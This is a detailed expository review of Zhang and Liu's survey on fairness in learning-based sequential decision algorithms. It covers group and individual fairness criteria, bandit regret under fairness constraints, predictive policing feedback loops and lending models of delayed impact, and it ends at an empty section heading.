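# Zhang and Liu's Survey of Fairness in Sequential Decision Algorithms

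## What the survey covers and how it sorts the research

Banks, employers and courts use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, who gets an interview, and who seems likely to reoffend. The algorithms learn from records of past cases and can reproduce the bias in those records. Researchers in algorithmic fairness try to define such bias mathematically and remove it. Most of their work has looked at a single round of decisions, but in practice a bank lends every day, learns from who repays, and changes its lending rule.

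*Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* surveys the smaller body of work on fairness in repeated decisions. Xueru Zhang and Mingyan Liu, both then at the University of Michigan, posted it online on 14 January 2020. Springer published it in 2021 as chapter 18 of the *Handbook of Reinforcement Learning and Control*.

In the chapter version, Zhang and Liu (2021) start from known cases of bias. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, is biased against black defendants. The job platform XING ranked less qualified men above more qualified women. Researchers had already proposed many remedies, which alter the training data, constrain the training or adjust the algorithm's output afterwards. Zhang and Liu object that most studies of these remedies measured only the immediate effect. For example, a lender may meet a fairness rule by lending to people who later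 default, which lowers their credit scores.

### The fairness criteria

Zhang and Liu write Y = 1 for a person who would produce the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, and Y = 0 for a person who would not. Ŷ is the prediction, and Ŷ = 1 means acceptance. Z is the person's group, a or b. The function that turns a person's observed features, and sometimes group, into a yes or no (or a probability of yes) is the decision rule. Group fairness requires some statistic of the rule to be equal across groups, and the survey uses four versions:

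- Demographic parity, or equal acceptance rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = b).
- Equal opportunity, or equal acceptance rates among qualified people: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = b).
- Equalized odds, which adds to equal opportunity the same condition for unqualified people: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = b) for both y = 0 and y = 1.
- Equalized loss, or equal rates of prediction error: P(Ŷ ≠ Y | Z = a) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | Z = b).

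In a footnote, Zhang and Liu let the second of these, "equal opportunity", also mean equal false positive rates, depending on context. That is a different requirement, which protects unqualified people from unequal treatment but guarantees nothing to qualified people. This report uses the term in its usual sense, given by the formula above.

The criteria can conflict even when the algorithm makes no mistakes. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, with 60 qualified in group a and 30 in group b. A perfect decision rule accepts every qualified applicant and no one else. It meets equal opportunity because every qualified applicant gets in, but it violates demographic parity because it accepts 60% of one group and 30% of the other. A decision-maker who wants parity has to reject some qualified applicants or accept some unqualified ones.

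| Decision rule | Accepted, a / b | Accepted among qualified, a / b | Errors, a / b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept exactly the qualified | 60% / 30% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Reject half of the qualified in a | 30% / 30% | 50% / 100% | 30% / 0% |
| Also accept 30 unqualified people in b | 60% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 30% |

Rejecting qualified people in group a violates equal opportunity, but accepting unqualified people in group b does not. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are therefore compatible if the decision-maker will tolerate the errors. The rule then violates both equalized loss and equalized odds, because it accepts 30 of the 70 unqualified people in b and none of those in a.

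The conflict is much harder to avoid with equalized odds. Let T be the acceptance rate among qualified people and F the rate among unqualified people, both the same in each group. A group in which a share q is qualified then has an overall acceptance rate of qT + (1 − q)F. With qualified shares of 0.6 and 0.3, setting the two groups' overall rates equal gives (0.6 − 0.3)(T − F) = 0, so T must equal F. The rule would have to accept qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

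Individual fairness compares people instead of groups, and the survey uses two forms. "Fairness through awareness" requires that similar people get similar treatment: |p(i) − p(j)| ≤ D(i, j), where p(i) is the probability of choosing person i and D measures how different two people are. Meritocratic fairness forbids favouring the less qualified: p(i) > p(j) only if i's expected qualification is higher than j's. A decision-maker may still treat unequal candidates alike, for instance by lottery, but must give equally qualified people equal chances. Zhang and Liu do not specify how to measure similarity or qualification because, they say, it depends on the context. A bank that may choose its own D can therefore make almost any two applicants count as different.

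### The feedback loop

The reason to study repeated decisions is that they create a feedback loop. Decisions about people change what those people do, organisations periodically retrain their algorithms on the results, and the retrained algorithms make the next decisions. If an algorithm serves a group badly at the start, it may serve that group worse after each retraining.

The introduction to the 2020 survey gives one example backed by solid measurement. Aneja and Avenancio-León (2019) found that incarceration significantly reduces people's access to credit, which in turn substantially increases reoffending. They call this a "credit-driven crime cycle" because reoffending leads back to prison. The study is good evidence that decisions change behaviour, but as Zhang and Liu describe it, no algorithm learns from the results, so it doesn't test the retraining half of the loop.

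Zhang and Liu's voice-assistant example is mostly conjecture. A 2018 news investigation found that Amazon's Alexa and Google Home work much better for native speakers than for non-native ones. The rest of the example is hypothetical: if non-native speakers give up on the product, the training data will contain fewer of their voices, the next model will understand them less well, and more of them will leave. Zhang and Liu cite no count of people who stopped using a voice assistant for this reason. They also write that similar loops "have been observed" in recommender systems, credit markets and policing. That claim is too strong at least for policing, because the study they cite derives the loop from a mathematical model.

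Zhang and Liu call these loops "negative", meaning harmful, which can confuse readers with an engineering background. *FairSense* (2025), a simulation framework for long-term fairness, follows the control-theory usage, in which a negative loop resists change and a positive loop pushes a system further and further from where it began. Most of the loops that worry Zhang and Liu are positive in this sense. The later *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) divides loops more finely, into five types, and labels some of them "adversarial" because they operate through the strategic behaviour of the people affected.

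### Two ways of sorting

Zhang and Liu sort the research by whether decisions change the underlying population. They list twelve papers in which decisions leave the population unchanged and ten in which decisions change it. For example, an applicant pool that looks the same every month, whatever the employer decided the month before, fits the first group, while borrowers whose credit scores rise or fall after a loan fit the second.

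The abstract describes the unchanged side as work in which past decisions have no impact on the population "and thus no impact on future data". But decisions can affect future data without changing the population. A bank, for example, sees repayment only from the people it accepted, a problem known as selective labels. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, treat this as a source of unfairness in its own right, because a bank may also hold less data about groups it used to exclude. The survey includes such cases on the unchanged side. In one of the twelve papers, an employer learns whether an applicant was qualified only by hiring that applicant, and in the policing study, crime records depend on where the patrols went. The division makes sense as one about whether people change, but it does not separate studies with feedback from studies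 without it.

Zhang and Liu also label every paper by problem type. In a P1 problem the aim is to learn a nearly optimal decision rule quickly, from partial information, while losing as little as possible along the way. In a P2 problem past decisions alter the population's features. The aim is then to find the best rule at each step and to understand what that rule, and any fairness requirement on it, does to the population. Counting the labels in the two lists gives this:

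| | P1: learn a good rule quickly | P2: track the rule's effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions leave the population unchanged | 12 papers | 0 papers |
| Decisions change the population | 2 papers | 8 papers |

The two P1 papers in the lower row both use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by acting and observing rewards. Decisions in these papers do change the people who come later, but the main question is how fast an algorithm can find a good rule that is also fair. The two ways of sorting therefore do not coincide, although Zhang and Liu introduce the whole changed-population half as "P2". The cell for P2 papers with an unchanged population is empty because Zhang and Liu define P2 to include an effect on the population.

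The two lists also differ in which fairness criteria the papers use, though Zhang and Liu do not mention this. Six of the twelve unchanged-population papers use one of the two individual criteria, compared with one of the ten in the other list, where demographic parity and equal opportunity are the most common criteria. Findings from one list therefore do not carry over easily to the other, because the papers usually differ in what they mean by "fair" as well as in what they assume about the population.

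In the half on decisions that change the population, Zhang and Liu group models by how many steps they cover. Three papers model the effects of a decision for one step. The others model them over many rounds, with changes either in people's qualifications or in each group's share of the people who supply the data. One of the ten papers is Zhang and Liu's own, written with Mohammad Mahdi Khalili and Cem Tekin, and it supplies much of the material on group shares. The policing study is in neither list, although it has its own section.

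### The two versions and their reception

The 2020 and 2021 texts are nearly identical. Both end with a short section on reinforcement learning, without a conclusion or a list of open problems. Zhang and Liu mention the gaps only in passing: the right measure of similarity between people may be unknown, perfect decision rules are infeasible, some guarantees depend on conditions that are hard to verify, and decision-makers rarely know what makes users stay or leave.

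The 2020 version lists 45 references, and the chapter lists 44. The chapter omits "From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality", a 2019 paper by Hussein Mouzannar, Mesrob Ohannessian and Nathan Srebro, whose model of changing qualifications takes up several pages of the survey. The chapter still includes those pages but credits the model to citation number 34, a general survey of bias in machine learning by Mehrabi and colleagues. Its text never names Mouzannar, Ohannessian or Srebro, so a reader who has only the book cannot tell whose model it is. The 2020 version has the correct reference.

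Later surveyors have mostly mentioned Zhang and Liu's survey to show how their own differ from it, and not always accurately. In *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) call it the closest earlier work to theirs and say the overlap is in the sections on bandits and reinforcement learning. (In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly picks among options and learns the reward only of the option picked.) They also list long-term fairness among their own additions, which is odd, since much of the second half of Zhang and Liu's survey covers long-term effects on the population. Their other additions, such as practical applications and a discussion of open challenges, do go beyond the earlier survey.

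Zhang and Liu cover bandits in a section called "Bandits, Regret, and Fair Regret", and seven of their twelve unchanged-population papers are bandit studies. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from the AIES conference on AI and ethics, are therefore wrong to write that Zhang and Liu proceeded "without considering bandit settings". Their other criticism, that Zhang and Liu lack "a critical comparative analysis" of the definitions, methods and applications of fair reinforcement learning, is fairer. Zhang and Liu explain one model after another and compare a few directly, but they never weigh the definitions or methods against each other as a whole.

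Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, make the same complaint about missing comparison and say that the survey covers "one facet" of long-term fairness. That seems right, since their own review also covers, for example, populations that shift for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. But they sort methods much as Zhang and Liu did, into those where decisions affect the environment and those where they don't.

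The two teams sometimes classify a paper differently. Zhang and Liu place two 2018 studies among the changed populations, but Gohar and colleagues mark them as "not impacted". One study models lending, where credit scores change after a loan, and the other models users who leave when they are served badly. There is an argument for "not impacted" in the lending study, because it follows the population for only one step and the lender never updates its rule. The label is hard to defend for the other study, because the departures change the data for every later round.

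## Learning fairly when decisions leave the population unchanged

A lender that opens in a new town doesn't know which applicants will repay. It can only find out by lending, and it will make mistakes while it learns. Many of the studies in *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* that assume an unchanged population examine how much a fairness rule slows this learning.

### Bandits, regret and merit

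The usual model is the bandit problem. In round t the decision-maker picks one of K options, k_t, and sees only its reward, a random amount between 0 and 1 with unknown mean g(k_t). Regret is the reward lost compared with always picking the best option:

Regret(T) = T · max g(k) − Σ E[g(k_t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

If the best option has an average reward of 0.7 and the decision-maker picks one with an average reward of 0.5, regret grows by 0.2 in that round. A good algorithm makes total regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

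*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) added meritocratic fairness to this problem. An option might stand for a class of loan applicants whom a loan officer cannot tell apart. An algorithm is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never gives one option a higher chance than another unless its mean reward is higher. Someone who already knew the means could pick the best option every time, which obeys this rule and loses no reward. Fairness reduces reward because the algorithm has to learn the means. Ordinary bandit algorithms favour options with little data in order to gather more, and some of those options turn out to be worse than the ones passed over.

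The algorithm that Joseph and colleagues propose, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval for each option's mean. Suppose there are four options:

| Option | Confidence interval | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| A | [0.6, 0.8] | 1/3 |
| B | [0.5, 0.65] | 1/3 |
| C | [0.4, 0.55] | 1/3 |
| D | [0.1, 0.3] | 0 |

The intervals of A and B overlap, so either could be better and both must have the same chance of being chosen. The same goes for B and C. A and C don't overlap, so the algorithm can be confident that A is better, but it must still give them the same chance because each must have the same chance as B. D overlaps with none of them, so the algorithm drops it permanently. As rewards come in, the intervals narrow and the chain of overlaps breaks up.

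If δ is below 1/√T, the regret of FairBandits is at most of order √(K³T ln(TK/δ)). Zhang and Liu compare this with K log T/Δ for UCB, a standard algorithm with no fairness rule, where Δ is the gap between the best option and a worse one. This comparison overstates how much fairness adds to regret, because the UCB bound depends on the gap and the FairBandits bound doesn't. As Joseph and colleagues point out, without assumptions about the gap, even an unconstrained algorithm must have regret of order √(KT) on some problems. Without those assumptions, fairness multiplies regret by roughly K, ignoring logarithms, and the √T factor is present with or without fairness.

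The K³ comes from a hard case in which neighbouring options have means about 1/(3K) apart and are sometimes exactly tied. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so telling neighbours apart takes about K² observations of each option. Until then a fair algorithm has to choose uniformly, so it observes each option only about once every K rounds and needs about K³ rounds in total. During those rounds its average reward is about 1/2, while the best option's is about 2/3. Ignoring constants, this takes 1,000 rounds with ten options and a million with a hundred. By contrast, UCB starts to do well after a number of rounds proportional to K.

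Zhang and Liu reverse this result by writing that the average regret per step is far greater than 1 once T is at least of order K³ (T = Ω(K³)). This is impossible because rewards lie between 0 and 1. It also contradicts their own bound, which after division by T becomes √(K³ ln(TK/δ)/T) and shrinks as T grows. The original paper has "far less than 1". On some problems, every fair algorithm loses a constant amount per round for at least order K³ ln(1/δ) rounds. FairBandits' average loss then falls towards zero as T grows well beyond K³.

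Fairness can slow learning much more when the decision-maker also sees each candidate's features. If expected reward is a linear function of the features, the number of rounds a fair algorithm needs grows polynomially with the number of features. But Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair algorithm may need exponentially many rounds, where an unconstrained one would not, if people repay exactly when they meet every condition on some unknown list, such as having a degree and a clean driving record.

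### Learning who counts as similar

Meritocratic fairness measures merit by expected reward. "Fairness through awareness" requires that two people's chances of selection differ by no more than D, a measure of how different the people are. Usually nobody can specify D. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that learns D over successive rounds. In each round, the algorithm receives k candidates with d features each, sets a selection probability for each candidate, and draws one at random. D has the Mahalanobis form D(x, y) = ‖Ax − Ay‖, which is ordinary distance after an unknown matrix A has reweighted and mixed the features, so income might count heavily and postcode not at all.

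The algorithm learns from a regulator who can recognise unfairness but can't quantify it. After each round, the regulator names every pair of applicants whose probabilities differed too much. Suppose the algorithm guesses that two applicants are 0.3 apart and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. If the regulator objects, the true distance is below 0.3; otherwise it is at least 0.3. If the probabilities had differed by only 0.1, the lack of an objection would not have shown whether the distance was below 0.3. The square of the distance D is linear in the d² entries of AᵀA, so what the algorithm learns from one round's applicants also applies to later ones.

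The algorithm's regret relative to the best fair policy is of order k²d² log T + d√T, up to further logarithmic factors. The algorithm breaks the fairness rule by more than ε in at most order k²d² log(d/ε) rounds. These guarantees are strong, but they require a regulator who sees the selection probabilities as well as the outcomes, checks every pair in every round (1,225 pairs for 50 applicants) and never makes a mistake. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) takes up problems that Gillen and colleagues left open, but it also relies on an auditor who can spot violations each round.

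### Combining experts who are each fair

Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, study a decision-maker advised by several "experts", each of whom is fair. In every round it follows one expert, chosen at random with probabilities it sets, and then sees how well all of them did. If people arrive from one fixed distribution, the problem is easy because the decision-maker can find the best expert, follow it and inherit its fairness. Blum and colleagues instead let an adversary choose the outcomes, as a worst-case model of changes such as those in the economy.

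In that setting no algorithm can guarantee both low regret and equal opportunity. Their proof for algorithms that ignore group membership uses two experts. One rejects everybody. The other is wrong about slightly more than a quarter of people, whatever their group or qualification. Groups A and B are equally large, and people arrive in two phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified share of A | 50% | 50% |
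| Qualified share of B | 0% | 100% |
| Errors from rejecting everybody | 25% | 75% |
| Errors of the other expert | just over 25% | just over 25% |

To keep regret low, the decision-maker must reject nearly everybody in phase 1 and switch to the other expert in phase 2. All of B's qualified members arrive after the switch, so the decision-maker rejects about 25% of them. Half of A's qualified members arrive before the switch, when it rejects nearly everybody, so it rejects about 62.5% of them overall. This happens even though both experts are fair and both groups have the same share of qualified people over the whole period.

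Blum and colleagues prove that algorithms that use group membership can also fail when the disadvantaged group makes up less than 49% of arrivals and the adversary can react to what the algorithm has done. Zhang and Liu leave out the condition on group size.

Equalized loss, by contrast, is achievable with a separate learner for each group. Each learner uses the multiplicative weights method, in which every expert starts with equal weight, loses weight with each error, and is followed in proportion to its remaining weight. The method does about as well as the best expert, and hardly any better. Because each expert has the same error rate in both groups, the two learners end up close to the same rate. The argument doesn't work for equal opportunity, which concerns only errors about qualified people. Regret is based on all errors, and the total can be low even if one group's qualified members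 suffer most of them.

A single shared learner can fail to achieve even equalized loss. An adversary can send members of group A whenever the experts' records are tied, and members of group B whenever the wrong expert has the better record. Separate learners for each group also fail if they are too good at tracking changes, because they may beat the best expert in one group but not in the other.

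The positive result has two practical limits. The law may forbid using group membership, for instance in hiring. Equalized loss is also a weak protection. Blum and colleagues give the example of a college that admits everyone from one ethnic group and nobody from another. If half of each group is qualified, the college is wrong about 50% of each group and so satisfies the criterion.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted people

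Blum and colleagues assume that the decision-maker eventually sees every outcome. A lender, however, sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts. This problem, called selective labels, can make an unfair rule look fair. Suppose each of two groups has 100 qualified applicants, and a bank has so far accepted 80 of them in group a and 20 in group b. A new rule that would accept 90% of those known good borrowers in each group looks equal in the bank's records. If it rejects everyone the bank rejected before, it accepts 72 of the 100 qualified applicants in group a and 18 of the 100 in group b.

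Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, require fairness in the whole population in every round. They work mainly with equal false positive rates, but the same results hold for false negative rates. Their algorithm starts by accepting everybody. This is fair because the acceptance rate is 100% in every group, and it reveals every outcome. The algorithm then uses these outcomes to identify which rules are fair enough, and keeps learning while choosing only among those.

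More exploration increases both fairness and regret. For any α between 1/4 and 1/2, the algorithm has regret of order T^(2α) compared with the best fair rule, and it exceeds the permitted unfairness by order T^(−α). With 10,000 applicants and constants ignored, α = 1/4 gives a regret of 100 and an excess of 0.1, while α = 1/3 gives about 460 and 0.05. Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off. They call the added regret mild, and their result contrasts strikingly with Blum's impossibility result, but they assume that applicants come from a fixed distribution. The opening phase is also hard to imagine outside small loans or online advertising, since a parole board, for example, would have to release every prisoner who came before it.

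Lee and colleagues simulate a more selective way to explore, in which an applicant's chance of a loan rises with the model's uncertainty about that applicant. This tends to help groups on which the lender has little data, although the policy favors no group as such. In data simulated with varying degrees of bias, this approach could improve fairness measures without an explicit fairness constraint and without reducing the lender's utility, but no real lender has tested it here. Lee and colleagues also warn that random exploration can give two similar applicants different answers, which may breach anti-discrimination law.

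### Predictive policing and its records

Police departments face a version of selective labels when they use crime records to decide where to patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. The goal is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime.

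If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random value, with probabilities that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols are certain to go to the 11% area in the long run, though its correct share is 11/21, or 52.4%. When patrols are split evenly, that area produces 52.4% of new records. But once it gets 52.4% of patrols, it has both more visits and more crime per visit, so it produces 54.8% of new records and its share of patrols keeps growing.

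The correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If one area gets 90% of patrols and the other gets 10%, the department drops each crime discovered in the first area with probability 90% and each crime discovered in the second with probability 10%. It then keeps records at rates of 0.9 × 0.1 × (crime rate) in the first area and 0.1 × 0.9 × (crime rate) in the second. The patrol factors are equal, so the ratio of these rates is the ratio of the true crime rates.

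Crimes reported by residents also weaken the feedback loop, since they don't depend on where officers go. When reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the area with an 11% crime rate 53.6% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. The error is larger when the crime rates are 10% and 20%, with the 20% area getting 73% of patrols instead of 67%. All of this assumes that residents' reports and officers' discoveries both track true crime. If they don't, the correction may fail too.

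Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with estimated drug use in Oakland. When paired with the second busiest area, the busiest should have received 56.7% of patrols. The urn model assigned it 100% when it used only discovered crimes, and the correction brought the share close to 56.7%. They then simulated PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, whose predictions varied widely between runs and missed the correct rates. The corrected version's predictions fluctuated around those rates.

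In the urn model, crime rates never change, but the records depend heavily on past patrols. The model is therefore a counterexample to the inference, in the abstract of Zhang and Liu's survey, that future data will be unchanged if the population is unchanged.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomized trial of predictive policing in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with twenty target boxes, each 500 feet square. The map came at random from either an algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers didn't know which. Over 510 test days, the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but so did the opportunity for them, since those boxes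 had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third, Foothill, at 8.5% against 14.9%.

The trial is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not greatly change the racial mix of arrests. It can't show that either kind of patrol was unbiased, because the analysts' maps may have been biased too, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether arrests in general were biased. Brantingham and Mohler also have a conflict of interest, disclosed in the published version, because they co-founded PredPol and are directors of it.

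We can learn even less from the trial about the feedback loop. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, so arrests did not feed back into its forecasts. Ensign's strongest results concern crimes that officers discover themselves. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or discretionary offences instead. Arrests doubled in the boxes, which suggests why, since a system trained on arrests would have sent more patrols back to those places. Daily randomization also makes the loop harder to detect. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions and drew on a shared crime history, so any distortion that built up over time could have affected both. A direct test would keep some districts on the algorithm and others off it for months, and would feed officers' own discoveries back into the forecasts.

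## When decisions change people's qualifications

A loan can raise or lower a borrower's credit score, so a fairness rule that leads to more loans for a group can raise or lower the group's credit standing.

### The effect of a single round of loans

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, follow two groups through one round of lending. Each applicant has a credit score x and repays with probability p(x), which rises with the score. Repaying adds points and defaulting removes them, so an accepted applicant's expected score change is

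Δ(x) = (points gained) · p(x) − (points lost) · (1 − p(x)).

A group's average score change is the sum of π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x) over all scores, where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the lender accepts them, and Δ(x) is the average score change among those accepted. Rejected applicants' scores are treated as unchanged. A decision rule causes active harm if the group's average score falls. It causes relative harm if the average is lower than it would be under a lender that only maximises profit, and relative improvement if it is higher.

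Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the score on average only if the repayment probability is above 2/3. A lender that gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default breaks even at a probability of 0.8, so it turns away people between 2/3 and 0.8, whom a loan would help on average. The table shows a group divided into fifths by repayment probability. The lender accepts the safest fifth first.

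| Repayment probability of the next fifth | Expected change per borrower | Share of group accepted so far | Average change across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +52.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 0.7 | +7.5 | 40% | +12 |
| 0.6 | −15 | 60% | +9 |
| 0.5 | −37.5 | 80% | +1.5 |
| 0.3 | −82.5 | 100% | −15 |

Each additional fifth of the group that the lender accepts gains less than the one before, so the group's average score first rises and then falls as acceptance increases. Without a fairness rule, the lender accepts 20%. A rule that raises acceptance to 40% brings relative improvement. At 60% it causes relative harm, although the average score still rises, and at 100% it causes active harm.

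Profit-seeking alone never causes active harm as long as the lender's break-even point is stricter than the borrower's, as it is here. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement or decline. To equalise acceptance rates, a lender can make more loans in the disadvantaged group or fewer in the other. If the disadvantaged group is small, a few bad loans there cost less than many lost customers elsewhere, so small groups run the greatest risk of too much lending. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the lender was already accepting a larger share of its good borrowers than of the other group's.

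Liu and colleagues then simulated lending with 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, with black borrowers as 18% of the population and white borrowers as 82%. Repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points, and defaulting lowered it by 150. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers. Equal opportunity did not, and its effect was similar to that of maximizing profit alone. When a default cost ten times as much, no rule caused active harm. That lender breaks even only at a repayment probability of 91%, so it lends very cautiously even without a fairness rule.

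The scores and repayment rates are real, but Liu and colleagues chose the point changes instead of following actual borrowers. The simulation shows that harm from demographic parity is plausible at realistic repayment rates, but it can't show how often it occurs. In their introduction, Zhang and Liu illustrate delayed harm with equal opportunity. The theory allows equal opportunity to cause harm, but in this simulation only demographic parity did active harm. Liu and colleagues also point out that a lender that underestimates a group's scores lends too little to it, which leaves more room for a fairness rule to help.

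As an alternative, they suggest raising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. This requires a good forecast of how loans affect people. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, present ELF, a learning algorithm that lets users cap the probability of returning a rule with an unfair delayed impact. Gohar and colleagues explain that such methods estimate delayed impact by reweighting outcomes observed after decisions, so they need records of those outcomes.

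### Many rounds of decisions

Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, ask whether two groups eventually become equally qualified. (This is the preprint of the 2019 paper missing from the chapter's references.) Let q be a group's qualification rate. In the next round it becomes

q(t+1) = q(t) · f₁ + (1 − q(t)) · f₀,

where f₁ is the probability that a qualified person stays qualified and f₀ is the probability that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both depend on how many qualified and unqualified members of the group the lender accepts. The functions are the same for both groups, and the lender can see exactly who is qualified.

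Without a fairness rule, the lender accepts all qualified people and nobody else. Demographic parity forces it either to reject qualified people in group a or to accept unqualified people in group b, as in the earlier example with 60 and 30 qualified people per hundred. Suppose the groups are equally large and a good acceptance earns 1:

- If a bad acceptance costs 0.5, accepting an unqualified person is cheaper than rejecting a qualified one. The lender accepts all qualified people and (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 43%, of the unqualified people in group b.
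- If a bad acceptance costs 2, the lender accepts no unqualified people and only 0.3/0.6, or half, of the qualified people in group a.

Rejecting qualified people in group a leads to equality, but possibly at a low level. Both groups now have the same share of accepted people, all of them qualified, so f₁ and f₀ take the same values in both. Subtracting one group's update equation from the other's gives

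gap(t+1) = (f₁ − f₀) · gap(t).

If f₁ is 0.9 and f₀ is 0.2, the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21 and then to about 15. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that the gap disappears if staying qualified is at least as easy as becoming qualified, apart from some exceptional starting points. But group b receives the same decisions as it would without the fairness rule, so its qualification rate ends up at the same level as it would have anyway, and group a's rate converges to that level. The rule never makes the population more qualified, and may make it less qualified.

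Accepting unqualified people in group b doesn't guarantee equality. Group a's treatment doesn't change, while group b gets extra acceptances. If those acceptances train or encourage people, group b can catch up, and the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without the rule. If they weaken the incentive to qualify, group b may remain behind. Critics of affirmative action make a similar argument, the mismatch hypothesis, that accepting unqualified people can reduce the number of qualified people over time. The model allows both outcomes because it leaves f₁ and f₀ open.

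Demographic parity can even prevent equality between groups that would have converged without it. In other cases where the groups would have converged anyway, it speeds up convergence enough to increase the lender's total profit. Mouzannar and colleagues don't test these results against data. They show that the share of American adults with a bachelor's degree rose from 13% of men and 8% of women in 1967 to 32% and 33% in 2015, but only to illustrate that populations change gradually.

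### Investing in qualifications

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, give people an explicit reason to become qualified. A person can pay a cost C to qualify and receives a reward w if accepted. Some unqualified people get in too, so investing is worthwhile only if

w · (T − F) > C,

where T is the acceptance rate among qualified members of the person's group and F is the rate among its unqualified members. Suppose the reward is 1 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A group with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 will have a qualification rate of 80%. A group with T = 0.6 and F = 0.3 will have a rate of only 30%, although its members face the same costs. If the decision-maker accepted everybody, nobody would have a reason to invest.

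An equilibrium is a state that repeats itself from round to round. If one rule can identify qualified people perfectly in both groups, only one equilibrium includes any qualified people, and in it both groups have the highest achievable qualification rate. But the same features can mean different things in different groups. For example, recommendation letters often emphasise different traits in qualified men and qualified women.

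Zhang and Liu describe two cases in which a perfect rule exists for each group separately but not for both together. A compromise rule can give both groups the same qualification rate, but a small disturbance drives the population away from this unstable equilibrium. If slightly more men qualify, a college gains by adjusting its rule to suit men. It then recognises fewer of the qualified women, so fewer women invest, and the next update favours men even more. Under certain conditions, the population settles in a stable equilibrium where one group reaches its best possible qualification rate and the other falls short.

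If one group also faces much higher costs, the groups' qualification rates differ at every equilibrium, and no stable equilibrium favours that group. Subsidising its investment raises its qualification rate at equilibrium, whether or not a perfect rule exists. The subsidy has to help people become qualified, for example by paying tuition at a good school. Liu, Wilson and colleagues contrast this with subsidies that only help people look qualified, such as funding for test preparation that leaves a student no readier for college. Those subsidies can harm disadvantaged groups.

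Separate rules for each group also work if each rule is perfect, since both groups then reach their best qualification rate. Imperfect separate rules can keep the rate low in a group that starts with few qualified members, because the best rule for that group alone may discourage investment more than a shared rule would. Zhang and Liu call separate rules an "effective intervention" and say that at least one group can benefit even when no perfect rule exists, but they don't mention this risk to the other group.

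### Intervening elsewhere

Zhang and Liu also describe three models that cover more than the final decision. In Hu and Chen's model of the labour market, workers must pass through a temporary market before they can enter a permanent one, and education costs less for a group with a better reputation. Requiring demographic parity only in temporary hiring makes the groups' reputations converge, whereas using the same hiring standards for everyone lets them diverge.

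Kannan and colleagues study a college that admits students by exam score and an employer that later hires graduates by their grades. If the exam is perfectly accurate, or if the college is highly selective and hides its grades, the college can set its admissions rules so that the employer's decisions satisfy equal opportunity and the employer has no reason to consider group membership. With noisy exams and informative grades, the college generally cannot achieve both, so fixing an earlier stage often isn't enough to make later decisions fair.

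Heidari and colleagues measure unfairness by the effort each group needs to get a good result, and assume that people imitate successful people like themselves. In their experiments, fairness constraints sometimes reduced segregation between groups and sometimes increased it. Zhang and Liu conclude that making this effort easier for disadvantaged people before they apply may also be an effective remedy.

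### Decisions without perfect knowledge

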